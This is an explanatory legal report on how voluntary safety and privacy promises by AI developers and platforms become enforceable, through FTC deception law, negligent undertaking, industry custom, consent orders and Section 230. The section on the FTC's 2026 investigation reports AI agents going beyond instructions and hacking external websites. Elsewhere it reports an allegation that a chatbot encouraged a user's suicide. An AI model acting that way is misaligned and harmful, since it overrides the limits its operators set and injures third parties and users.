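# Duties that AI developers claim beyond what the law requires, and how those duties come to be enforced

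## How a promise the law did not require can come to bind a company

Technology companies publish many promises that no statute or court ordered them to make. A chatbot company may say that it directs suicidal users to a helpline, or that it tells the police about users who threaten violence. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test a model for severe risks, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what they will do when the model crosses a stated threshold. A claimed duty is an obligation that a company says it accepts although no law imposed it at the time.

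A legal duty holds whether or not the company agreed to it, and somebody can go to court over a breach. At first, only the company enforces a duty it has claimed, and it can usually rewrite that duty easily. Unlike an advertising slogan such as "the safest AI in the world", a claimed duty commits the company to something an outsider could check, such as not releasing a model above a stated threshold without specific safeguards.

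Claimed duties can be enforced through deception law, contract, negligence, statute, purchasing and insurance. These routes differ in who can use them, what that person must prove, and what happens if they win. Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so US law matters most, and much of it varies by state.

### No general duty to rescue

Under the common law, which judges make case by case, a bystander who could easily save a stranger generally has no duty to try. People also have no general duty to stop one person from hurting another. In a 1989 case about county inspections, the Arizona Court of Appeals quoted the standard statement of this second rule, from section 315 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is a summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a private body, and courts often adopt its text. The rule has an exception for someone who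 has a "special relation" with the dangerous person or the victim. The best-known example is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists may owe a duty to people whom their patients threaten.

Courts disagree about how far the exception applies to businesses. In the Kansas Supreme Court's *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream & Dairy Stores* (2003), staff who knew of a tornado warning sent customers out of the store and told them only that a storm was coming. The tornado threw a truck into two customers' car on their way home. The court found no duty to warn about danger away from the premises. It declined to follow Wyoming's Supreme Court, which had held in 1987 that a cinema owed its patrons a warning about flooded roads.

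The rule protects only bystanders. Anyone whose own activity puts others at risk already owes them reasonable care, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that this general duty covers frontier developers too. Much therefore depends on how a company's conduct is described. A company that fails to report a dangerous user looks like a bystander, but it looks more like a participant if its model coached the user. Claimed duties matter most in the bystander case, because the company's own promise may be the only basis on which a court could find a duty.

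### Deception law

Deception law lets a public authority, and under some state statutes a customer, act against a company for misleading statements about its own conduct. The main federal provision is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces. In a policy statement from which two commissioners dissented, the FTC (1983) set out what it looks for:

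- a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead;
- a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and whom it would mislead;
- materiality, meaning that the matter is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

These elements are easier to prove than they sound. The FTC does not have to show that the statement actually deceived anyone. If a company aims a claim at children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it also treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material. It does not prove injury separately, because it regards injury and materiality as the same thing. Its list of deceptive practices includes failure to perform promised services, so a deception case can rest on a broken promise as well as a false description.

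Sellers are generally not liable for puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary buyers do not take seriously. But the FTC rejected that defense for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle", because the rest of the advertising was so inflated that buyers might believe the phrase. A disclaimer in small print may also fail to correct a misleading headline.

The usual outcome is a consent order, a settlement that binds the company to specified conduct with penalties for breach, as in many of the FTC's privacy cases. But section 5 does not require a company to promise anything, and a company that openly changes a promise before it changes its conduct will often have a good defence. Promises in safety frameworks also may not be material, since a threshold for biological weapons may not affect anyone's choice of chatbot. However, express safety claims are presumed to be material,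 so the company would have to argue that this one is not.

### Contract and promissory estoppel

Customers can enforce a promise that forms part of a contract. They have to show an agreement definite enough for a court to apply, something given in exchange, a breach and a loss. The normal remedy is enough money to put them in the position they would have been in if the company had kept its promise.

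Few claimed duties fit this easily. Developers tend to publish them in blog posts and policy documents outside the terms of service, which they also write, often to disclaim this sort of liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that wants strict liability for frontier AI, complains that developers also use contracts with business customers to push responsibility onto smaller firms.

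A claimant can turn to promissory estoppel when a promise was not part of a bargain. The claimant must show a clear and definite promise, reliance that the company should reasonably have expected, actual reliance, and an injustice that only enforcement can avoid. Courts may limit the award to what the claimant lost by relying. A general aspiration is not definite enough, and a claimant who first read the promise after the harm cannot have relied on it. Contract and promissory estoppel can both cover purely financial loss, but they mostly exclude strangers. A person attacked by a chatbot user, for example, usually has no contract with the chatbot company and has never relied on anything it said.

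### Undertaking: a service begun without obligation

Strangers have a better chance under negligence law. Someone who begins a protective service without having to, known as an undertaking, must then perform it with reasonable care. The Kansas Supreme Court quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo on this point: "The hand once set to a task may not always be withdrawn with impunity".

Section 323 of the Restatement covers services to the person who is later hurt. That person must prove that the defendant undertook a service, paid or unpaid, that it should have recognised as necessary for their protection, and that it performed the service carelessly. They must also prove that physical harm resulted, either because the carelessness increased the risk or because they relied on the service.

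Section 324A extends the same idea to third persons. A safety consultant whom an employer hires, for example, may owe care to the workers, a situation that the California Court of Appeal has had to consider. The service must be of a kind that the defendant should have recognised as necessary to protect the third person, and the claimant again has to prove carelessness and physical harm. One of three links must then connect them, of which the Kansas Court of Appeals' *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS* sets out the first two:

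- (a) the carelessness increased the risk of harm;
- (b) the defendant had taken on a duty that the recipient of the service owed to the third person;
- (c) the harm came about because the recipient or the third person relied on the undertaking.

Under both sections the remedy is damages, and the injured person or the family has to sue.

The classic example is the Sixth Circuit's *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930). Stewart was a passenger in a gas company's truck when a train hit it at a busy street crossing in Cleveland. No statute or ordinance required a watchman there, but the railway had long employed one, and Stewart knew it. The watchman was on duty that day, inside his shanty or just outside it, but he gave no warning until it was too late. Stewart took the lack of a warning to mean that the truck could cross.

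The trial judge told the jury that the watchman's absence amounted to negligence as a matter of law, and the railway appealed. Judge Hickenlooper wrote that if a statute had required the watchman, failure to provide the warning would have been negligence in itself. Without a statute, a jury would usually decide whether the crossing was dangerous enough to need a watchman. Here, though, the company had set its own standard of care and led travellers to rely on it, so it could no longer deny owing them a duty. The railway could still end the service, but it had to take reasonable care to give notice so that travellers' reliance did not become "a trap". Because the railway did not explain the late warning, negligence was the only inference left, and the court upheld the judgment for Stewart.

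The majority's decision depended largely on Stewart's knowledge of the watchman. If a traveller had never heard of the watchman, the majority reasoned, the watchman's absence alone would probably not have been negligence as a matter of law. Judge Tuttle agreed with the result but did not think the traveller's knowledge should matter. Tuttle reasoned that a railway running a publicly known warning service must expect any traveller to rely on it, and that what a particular traveller knows cannot change what the railway owes. The disagreement matters for AI companies because most people a monitoring programme might protect have never read the policy behind it. The suits against OpenAI over the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in British Columbia, concern a practice of this kind, referring dangerous users to the police.

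Later courts have required more than stated intentions to find an undertaking. The customers in the Kansas tornado case also relied on the shop's emergency plan, which told staff to direct people who wished to stay to a refrigerated "milk room" if someone sighted a tornado or a siren sounded. The court read the plan narrowly and found that it did not apply because no siren had sounded at the store, so the shop had not undertaken to give weather reports or shelter. In the Illinois Supreme Court's *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), parents had told their son that there would be no alcohol at a party but did nothing to enforce the rule, and a teenage guest died. The court found no voluntary undertaking because the parents had not acted on their words.

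The Kansas Supreme Court describes a case with the opposite outcome in the same opinion. International Harvester offered to monitor the oil in farmers' irrigation engines, tested samples, and told the farmers that the oil was fine. It was not, the engines suffered $160,000 in damage, and the farmers won. The company had actually tested the oil, and the farmers had relied on what it told them.

Under this doctrine, a technology company may therefore face less exposure for a published policy that nobody carries out than for a monitoring team that reads flagged conversations and then makes a poor decision. Claimants may also find it hard to show that the company "increased the risk". If the comparison is with what would have happened had the company never offered the service, a referral programme that misses a dangerous user has left the victim no worse off. The Kansas court, drawing on a leading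 treatise, observed that defendants in most successful cases had made matters worse, for instance by misleading the claimant into thinking that the danger had passed or by cutting off other help. A claimant suing a chatbot company would want similar evidence, for example that a parent did not call the police because the company seemed to be dealing with the matter.

### Industry custom and the standard of care

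When the law already imposes a duty of care, a duty that a developer claims can be evidence of what reasonable care required. The claimant in a negligence suit must prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and harm. Breach means falling below the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable person or company in the defendant's position. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that some scholars reduce this to an inequality, in which conduct is negligent if P × L > B. On the usual reading, P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of the precaution the defendant left out. In practice nobody knows these numbers precisely, so what other companies do becomes important evidence.

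Industry custom is only evidence of reasonable care, however. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York with coal barges in tow, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. According to the Second Circuit (1932), the only radio receivers on board belonged to the crew and did not work, so the tugs missed weather reports that should have sent them to shelter. Several other tows took shelter at the Delaware Breakwater after their masters received a forecast. The tug owner could truthfully say that only one line on the coast equipped its tugs with receivers.

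Judge Learned Hand rejected this excuse. He wrote in *The T.J. Hooper* that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and "Courts must in the end say what is required". A good receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it protected the tow. Because some owners had thought a receiver necessary, the court could say that they were right and the rest were "too slack".

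An industry therefore cannot protect itself from lawsuits by agreeing on a low standard. One company's voluntary precaution can also become evidence against its competitors, including those that never promised to take it.

### When a company's own rules are stricter than the law

Using a company's own rules against it is more contentious. Suppose a shop's manual tells staff to check the floor every fifteen minutes, a reasonable shop would check only every hour, and a customer slips forty minutes after the last check. The shop has broken its own rule but perhaps not the law.

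Florida's courts let the jury consider a company's internal policies, but those policies do not decide the case. In *Steinberg v. Lomenick* (1988), Florida's Third District Court of Appeal treated internal policies as some evidence of the standard of care, and quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's warning that a defendant's own conduct cannot replace the standard the law sets. A Florida District Court of Appeal (1989) also reasoned, as a matter of policy, that the law should encourage companies to set standards higher than the customary ones.

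New York goes further and requires judges to exclude internal rules that demand more than ordinary care. USLAW, a publication for defence lawyers, recounts that the court held this in *Branham v. Loews Orpheum Cinemas* (2006), where a moviegoer who had tripped over a child seated in the aisle tried to use the cinema's policy of checking its aisles every 15 to 20 minutes. The New York Appellate Digest's *Allowing in Evidence Internal Rules Which Imposed a Higher Standard of Care* reports a personal injury case, apparently about a subway train, in which the appeal court ordered a new trial on liability because the jury had seen such rules. In California, by contrast, Justice Stanley Mosk wrote in a concurrence that a hospital's own policy statements were "highly relevant" to whether it had been negligent, as quoted in Plaintiff Magazine's *The admissibility of a defendant's written policies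 and procedures*.

The argument against holding companies legally to their own voluntary standards is that liability would fall hardest on the most careful companies. A New York court observed in 1923 that the more carefully an employer regulated its workers' conduct, the more liability it would invite, and a federal appeals court said in 1982 that such a rule would penalise businesses that strive for excellence. An article on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary, collects both remarks. A company that expected to be penalised in this way would write vague rules or none. Defence lawyers make the argument most often, but most courts to address the question have declined to turn voluntary standards into legal duties, according to Hudson, writing on a blog about drug and device litigation.

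The argument is weaker for published promises. The manuals in these cases were internal, and most of the customers had never seen them. A company that advertises its rule gains trust from it and may lead people to drop their own precautions, as in *Erie*. The New York rule would also be hard to apply to frontier AI, because a judge who excludes a safety rule for going beyond ordinary care must first know what ordinary care is. A judge can draw on a century of experience with cinema aisles, but on little experience with models that might help someone attack a power grid.

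### Safety frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

Courts have only begun to hear negligence suits over general-purpose AI models, so the debate about safety frameworks is still mostly among scholars. Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Most states have not settled whether a model counts as a "product", which would make it subject to separate and partly stricter liability rules.

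Courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025), describes how a promise might become such a standard. Several companies commit to a precaution and carry it out consistently, experts come to regard it as sound, and a court then uses it as a measure of reasonable care. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a baseline is already forming around outside audits, risk analysis and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

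*Operational Agency* (2026) applies the tugboat case to AI, arguing that available safety logs and risk assessments create a duty to act on them, just as available radios created a duty to monitor the weather. The analogy is loose, but the difference favours the claimant. The *Hooper*'s master never heard the evening forecast, whereas a developer whose own tests flagged a danger is more like a master who heard it and sailed anyway.

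Frameworks may also help claimants show that misuse was foreseeable. A defendant can often escape liability for a stranger's misuse of its product if that misuse was unforeseeable. van der Merwe and colleagues note that many frontier companies openly acknowledge that serious misuse is possible. A company that has published a threshold for cyberattacks will struggle to argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable.

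Developers have also started to use the same documents in their defence. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him and that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of safety researchers. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and had published the results. In the cases of this type that Ramakrishnan found, each developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none pleaded that dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Once a company offers its testing as proof of care, a claimant can ask how the testing compared with what the company had said it would do.

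For very large harms, this defensive value gives negligence an advantage over strict liability, under which a developer pays no matter how careful it was. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth $5 billion faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage. It can spend $10 million to cut the chance to 1%, $50 million to cut it to 0.5%, or $200 million to cut it to 0.1%. Going from the first level of spending to the second costs $40 million more and removes 0.5% × $200 billion = $1 billion of expected harm. Going from the second to the third costs another $150 million and removes $800 million, so both increases are clearly worth it for society.

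Under strict liability, though, the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion. The second regime then saves it only $25 million (0.5% of $5 billion) and the third another $20 million, so a purely self-interested company would stop at the first. Under negligence, the better regimes also give it a chance of paying nothing. A general counsel can therefore tell the board that best practice offers some protection against ruin, an argument that would not be available under strict liability.

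There are serious limits, and several concern evidence. A claimant must show that the breach caused the injury, so a claim fails if the developer skipped a promised test that would have changed nothing. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks claimants will often be unable to show causation because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have repeatedly relaxed the proof of causation where the ordinary rule would shut out a whole class of deserving claimants, as they did for asbestos. That is probably right for suits in which chat logs survive, but it is less reassuring when a criminal has used a downloaded model and the developer has no records of its use.

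The Future of Life Institute objects more broadly that victims cannot prove negligence when information about the relevant choices stays inside a few laboratories. Litigation can force companies to hand over documents, but somebody still has to interpret them. Ramakrishnan observes that many independent evaluators used to work for the frontier developers and depend on them for access to models, which may make expert witnesses hard to find. The proposed remedy is to let a claimant reach the jury on the evidence of the model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned, for instance by urging a user to commit suicide.

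More seriously, liability can discourage the tests and risk assessments that frameworks promise. These help to show that a company took care, but they also show that it knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. A narrowly self-interested developer may therefore prefer not to investigate. Ramakrishnan calls this effect of tort law perverse, because society depends so heavily on developers to discover what their own models can do, and concludes that liability cannot be the main means of regulating AI. In 2024 Ramakrishnan had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and in the 2026 article attributes the change of view to the dangerous capabilities that are now emerging.

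Negligence law covers financial and emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, and most cases settle, often after years, without a ruling to guide other companies.

### Statute, purchasing and insurance

A legislature can turn a claimed duty into a legal one, as California did with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. A public authority then usually enforces the duty. It has to prove only the violation and can seek a penalty before anyone gets hurt. Courts may also treat breach of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, so the statute can strengthen private suits.

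A large buyer can write a promise into a purchase contract, or refuse to deal with a company that will not make the promise. The buyer can enforce the promise by taking its business elsewhere, and does not need to prove harm. A buyer can also use this power to press a company to give up a promise that restricts what the buyer may do.

Insurers can ask a company which precautions it takes and use the answers to set the price of cover or refuse it. If an answer turns out to be false, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim or cancel the policy, leaving the company to bear the loss itself. The insurer usually has to show first that the answer mattered to its decision.

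## Privacy policies and the Federal Trade Commission

In the 1990s most American websites had no general legal duty to publish a privacy policy. Many published one anyway, or gave assurances about privacy on registration forms. The FTC treated these statements like any other claim a seller makes to customers, so a site that broke its own policy could be liable for deception. *Beware* (2000), a note to clients from the law firm Wiggin and Dana, warned that website owners could face liability even though no legislation dealt specifically with online privacy policies.

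### GeoCities

GeoCities hosted free personal home pages and had more than 2 million members in 1998. Its membership form had mandatory questions and optional ones about education, income, marital status and occupation. According to the FTC, GeoCities told applicants that it would use their details only to send them the offers they had asked for, and that it would not release the optional answers without permission. In *GeoCities; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (1998), the FTC alleged that the company in fact sold, rented or otherwise disclosed the information to outsiders, who used it to target advertising. The FTC also alleged that GeoCities claimed to collect and keep the details of children who joined a club on the site, when outside volunteers did so.

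The FTC announced a settlement with GeoCities in August 1998, in its first case about internet privacy, and made the order final in February 1999. GeoCities admitted no violation and paid no penalty. The order barred the company, for twenty years, from misrepresenting how it collected or used personal information.

The order also imposed duties that GeoCities had never claimed, so a company that broke a narrow promise could end up with much broader obligations. GeoCities had to post a notice explaining what it collected, why, who would receive it and how members could have it removed. It had to obtain a parent's consent before collecting information from children aged 12 and under. It also had to ask third parties that already held members' data to delete it on request, and stop doing business with any that refused.

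The parental consent requirement matched the industry's own voluntary guidelines. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act later in 1998, before the GeoCities order became final, and the FTC adjusted the final order to fit the new law. Within about six months, parental consent had gone from a voluntary guideline to a term of one company's settlement and a requirement in a federal statute. Commissioner Orson Swindle voted for the order but cautioned that his vote did not necessarily mean he supported the same rules for other commercial sites.

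### Facebook's first order

The FTC's case against Facebook covered more promises and a much larger company. The FTC (2011) set out several of them alongside what it believed Facebook had actually done:

| What Facebook told users | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| Apps would see only the information they needed to operate | Apps could see nearly all of a user's personal data |
| Users could limit their data to "Friends Only" | Apps that those friends used could still obtain it |
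| Facebook had certified the security of "Verified Apps" | It had not |
| Facebook would not share personal information with advertisers | It did |
| Nobody could see photos and videos after a user deleted the account | Facebook still allowed access to them |

The FTC alleged that Facebook's claim to comply with the US-EU Safe Harbor Framework, a voluntary programme for transferring data from Europe, was also false. It further alleged that in December 2009 Facebook changed its site and made public some information that users may have set as private, such as their lists of friends, without warning them or asking for approval.

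Companies can otherwise defend a change in conduct by showing that they openly changed the promise first, but the allegation about Facebook's 2009 privacy changes limits that defence. Facebook already held data that people had shared under the old settings, and its settlement required it to get their express consent before overriding their preferences. The same argument would be harder to make about a safety framework, because a developer that weakens its testing policy for future models is not usually breaking terms under which customers gave it something.

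The order became final in August 2012. It barred Facebook from misrepresenting the privacy or security of personal information, and required a comprehensive privacy programme and independent audits every two years for twenty years. Facebook paid nothing and expressly denied liability. According to the FTC, Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented partly because of this denial.

### Why breach of an order costs more

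A company that deceives its customers for the first time usually faces no civil penalty under section 5. The FTC can negotiate a settlement or order the company to stop. But once an order is final, the government can seek a penalty for each violation of it. The maximum per violation was $11,000 when GeoCities settled and $16,000 when Facebook did, and it is now above $50,000.

The day before Facebook's order became final, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million. Facebook's settlement required no payment, according to MarTech's *FTC Approves Facebook Privacy Settlement Reached Last November*. Google had to pay because it was already under an order. According to the 2012 news report *US finalizes privacy settlement with Facebook*, Google had violated a broad clause against privacy misrepresentations, and Facebook's order contained a similar clause.

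The order also limited Facebook's freedom to revise its promises. The company could still change its privacy policy, but doing so would not release it from the audits or the privacy programme, which were due to last until 2032.

### The $5 billion penalty

The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook began to breach the order within months. Facebook had disclosed on its main privacy settings page that apps used by a person's friends could obtain that person's information. Four months after the order became final, Facebook allegedly removed this disclosure but kept sharing the data. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop letting developers collect data about their users' friends. It separately told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year, and the FTC alleged that some sharing went on until at least June 2018.

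The FTC also alleged that Facebook breached its duty to run a reasonable privacy programme by enforcing its rules for app developers inconsistently, often according to whether it benefited financially from the developer. A separate deception charge, not based on the 2012 order, concerned Facebook's use in advertising of phone numbers that users had supplied for a security feature.

Commissioners Simons, Phillips and Wilson approved a settlement in which Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. In 2012, Facebook had paid nothing over what they described as similar misrepresentations. In *In re Facebook, Inc* (2019), they argued that a court would almost certainly have awarded far less than $5 billion. Their best evidence was a case against Dish Network, a satellite television company, for breaking telemarketing rules. The court awarded $168 million,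 although the theoretical maximum was over $727 billion.

The settlement also changed how Facebook was run. A committee of independent directors would oversee privacy, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance every quarter, with civil and criminal penalties for false certification. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of each new product before launch. The outside assessor had to do its own testing and could not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers said. This suggests that the FTC had little confidence in the earlier audits, which had been in place during most of the alleged breaches.

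Two of the five commissioners dissented. According to the majority, they wanted more limits on data collection, thought the investigation was not thorough enough to justify leaving Zuckerberg out as a defendant, and considered the release of past claims too broad. Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020, although he called the alleged conduct "stunning" and "underhanded", according to *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020) by EPIC, a privacy group that had opposed the deal. Michel Protti, Facebook's chief privacy officer for product, said that the agreement had "already brought fundamental changes to our company", according to ETCentric's *Judge Greenlights Facebook’s $5B Agreement with the FTC* (2020).

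In 2023 the FTC told the company, by then called Meta, to show why the FTC should not modify the order again. According to the D.C. Circuit (2024), the reason was Meta's alleged failure to put an effective privacy programme in place. Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025) reports that the proposed additions included a ban on selling information about minors for targeted advertising, and that an appeal court had allowed Meta's challenge to go ahead. In April 2026 the government was still asking a court to reject Meta's attempt to stop the process, arguing that Meta settled knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). If the government is right, a company that signs a consent order risks further duties that it never agreed to.

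### AMG Capital and the cost of a first breach

For decades the FTC had another way to make a company pay for a first deception. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act allows it to ask a federal court for an injunction, and courts had read this to allow orders to return money as well. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lending business that a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion.

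The FTC can still seek refunds for deceptive practices, but the process is slower. Unless the company breached a specific FTC rule, the FTC must first obtain an administrative order, then sue, and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The decision did not affect civil penalties for breaching an order, so the FTC could still seek a penalty like Facebook's today. But it made a first breach cheaper, especially for an AI developer with millions of paying subscribers, because refunds of subscription fees could otherwise have been a large part of what it had to pay.

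### From privacy promise to privacy statute

California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, which took effect in July 2004, requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. The policy must list the kinds of information the site collects and the kinds of third parties with whom it may share them. Few national sites could afford to exclude Californians, so in practice the law reached well beyond the state. The Act also made it unlawful for a site to violate its posted policy, either knowingly and wilfully or negligently and materially. A company's own policy thus became enforceable under the Act as well as under general deception law.

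The 2003 Act left companies largely free to decide what to do with the data, provided they disclosed it. Later laws set substantive limits. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, gives people the right to see their data, have it deleted and stop its sale. A later ballot measure required collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Around twenty states now have general privacy laws, which vary in strength. A company covered by one of these laws cannot avoid its legal duties by promising less in its privacy policy.

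About twenty years passed between the GeoCities case and the date California's substantive privacy rights took effect. For most of that period, an American website's duties to its visitors depended mainly on what it had chosen to tell them.

### The advantage of a vague policy

Deception law penalises a company whose practices contradict its statements, but generally not one that says little about what it does. "Friends Only" was risky for Facebook because anyone could check whether it was true, whereas "we may share information with partners to improve our services" is compatible with almost any practice. A lawyer who wants to reduce the risk of an FTC case will therefore tend to prefer the vaguer wording, even though it is worse for users.

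Simons and colleagues, the FTC's majority in the 2019 Facebook case, wrote that how far companies should be able to collect and use data was a question for Congress, because the FTC's "100-year-old statute" did not give it free rein to impose such restrictions. Judge Kelly wrote that the allegations called into question the adequacy of the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook’s Record $5B FTC Settlement Wins Court Approval* (2020).

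The usual reply is that vague wording protects a company less than it seems to. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a 2023 law firm commentary, explains that the FTC looks at the "net impression" a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, including what it implies. The FTC has used this test to bring hundreds of cases over notoriously opaque privacy policies. Omissions also count. In the GeoCities case, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said websites' statements about data collection must be "accurate and complete".

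This test works well against a policy that sounds reassuring but turns out to mean nothing, and poorly against one that openly reserves the right to do whatever the company wants, since nobody who reads it gets a false impression. Kelley Drye also concedes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have had few chances to rule on the test's limits.

Section 5 also lets the FTC act against unfair practices, even by companies that promised nothing. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. This is harder to prove than a false statement.

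### AI pledges and the FTC's 2026 investigation

In July 2023, seven AI companies announced a set of safety pledges at the White House. The law firm Kelley Drye argued that the FTC could enforce the pledges even though, as press coverage stressed, they were voluntary. The FTC can act on promises made in a blog post or at a public event as well as in a privacy policy. The firm's best precedent was the group of cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor programme. Joining that programme was voluntary, but falsely claiming to comply with it was still deceptive.

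Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. It said that the pledges contained no enforcement terms, but that a company that broke them could be exposed under section 5. The firm also noted that commitments mentioning particular models applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, so a company could keep its word without applying those commitments to its existing products.

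Three years later the FTC opened a broad investigation of AI companies. The investigation began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC confirmed it on September 30, after Anthropic, OpenAI and others had disclosed that their AI agents had gone beyond instructions and hacked external websites, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Technology executives had signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House the day before, Ruberry reported in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026).

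On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long. The FTC sought marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. On the same day eight states sued OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws over the safety of its chatbot.

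On October 26, the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received demands to testify, but did not name them (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

OpenAI said that safety remained a top priority and that it would "engage constructively with the FTC". Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, found no statement from Anthropic in the first reports. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, and that the company would probably continue to attract disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs a White House task force on AI that has told companies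 to report rogue behaviour immediately. Because the FTC has so much discretion over whom to pursue, a company that considers itself a political target has some reason to worry.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, as it did with Facebook. A deception case would face a difficulty that the privacy cases did not. Facebook's promises concerned its users' own data, so it was easy to see why users would care. The owner of a website that an unreleased model hacked may never have bought anything from the developer or read its safety claims. The FTC would have to base a deception case on what the developer told its own customers, or use its unfairness power and prove injury to consumers.

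Even if the FTC won or settled such a case, the developer would probably pay no civil penalty for a first deception. A consent order could matter more. If the order required the developer to keep its safety claims accurate and submit to outside audits, a later breach could lead to a civil penalty, as it did for Facebook.

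## Content moderation rules on social media

Social media companies have also published long rules on what users may post, and promised to enforce them. American law did not require most of these rules, and a federal statute has made them hard to enforce in court.

The statute came out of a libel case. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early internet service, as the publisher of a libellous message that a user had posted. The court reasoned that Prodigy had made itself responsible for every message on its site by voluntarily removing some offensive ones. Bookshops and other distributors were usually liable only if they knew or had reason to know that what they sold was unlawful, so Prodigy would have been safer if it had removed nothing.

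Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996. Subsection (c)(1) prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts have read this to cover decisions to post, edit or remove what users write. Subsection (c)(2) separately protects companies that remove, in good faith, material they consider objectionable. A platform can generally remove a lawful post or leave it up without liability, though there are exceptions, such as for federal crimes and some sex trafficking claims.

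Platforms wrote detailed rules anyway, because few users or advertisers want a site full of abuse and fraud. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) argued in a court brief that nearly all of Meta's revenue depends on users trusting that its platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, are safe. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026.

### An employee's promise to one user

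Section 230 does not protect a company from every claim that involves a user's post. The main exception for promises comes from *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2009), decided by the Ninth Circuit. This federal appeals court covers California and other western states, so it hears many cases against technology companies.

Cecilia Barnes alleged that a former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo, with nude photographs and her work contact details. Men she did not know began to phone, email and visit her office expecting sex. She wrote to Yahoo four times asking it to remove the profiles, and got no answer. The day before a local news programme was due to report on the case, Yahoo's director of communications called her and said she would personally walk Barnes's statements over to the responsible division and that "they would take care of it". Barnes took no further action. The profiles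 stayed up for about two more months, until shortly after she sued.

The court held that Section 230 barred Barnes's claim of negligent undertaking, because the service that Yahoo had allegedly undertaken was removing content, and "removing content is something publishers do". It allowed her claim of promissory estoppel, which was based on her reliance on what the director had told her. The court reasoned that Yahoo's duty under this claim came from its promise, which only happened to be about removing content.

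The distinction is narrow, since both claims concerned the same phone call and the same failure to act. But it matters in practice because, under *Barnes*, people harmed by posts that a platform failed to remove mostly cannot bring undertaking claims and instead need a promise that they themselves relied on.

That promise must also be as clear and well defined as an offer to make a contract. Yahoo's director had promised a particular action on particular profiles to a person who had asked for it. The Ninth Circuit said that neither a "general monitoring policy" nor an attempt to help a particular person would be enough. It added that a company could easily avoid liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound.

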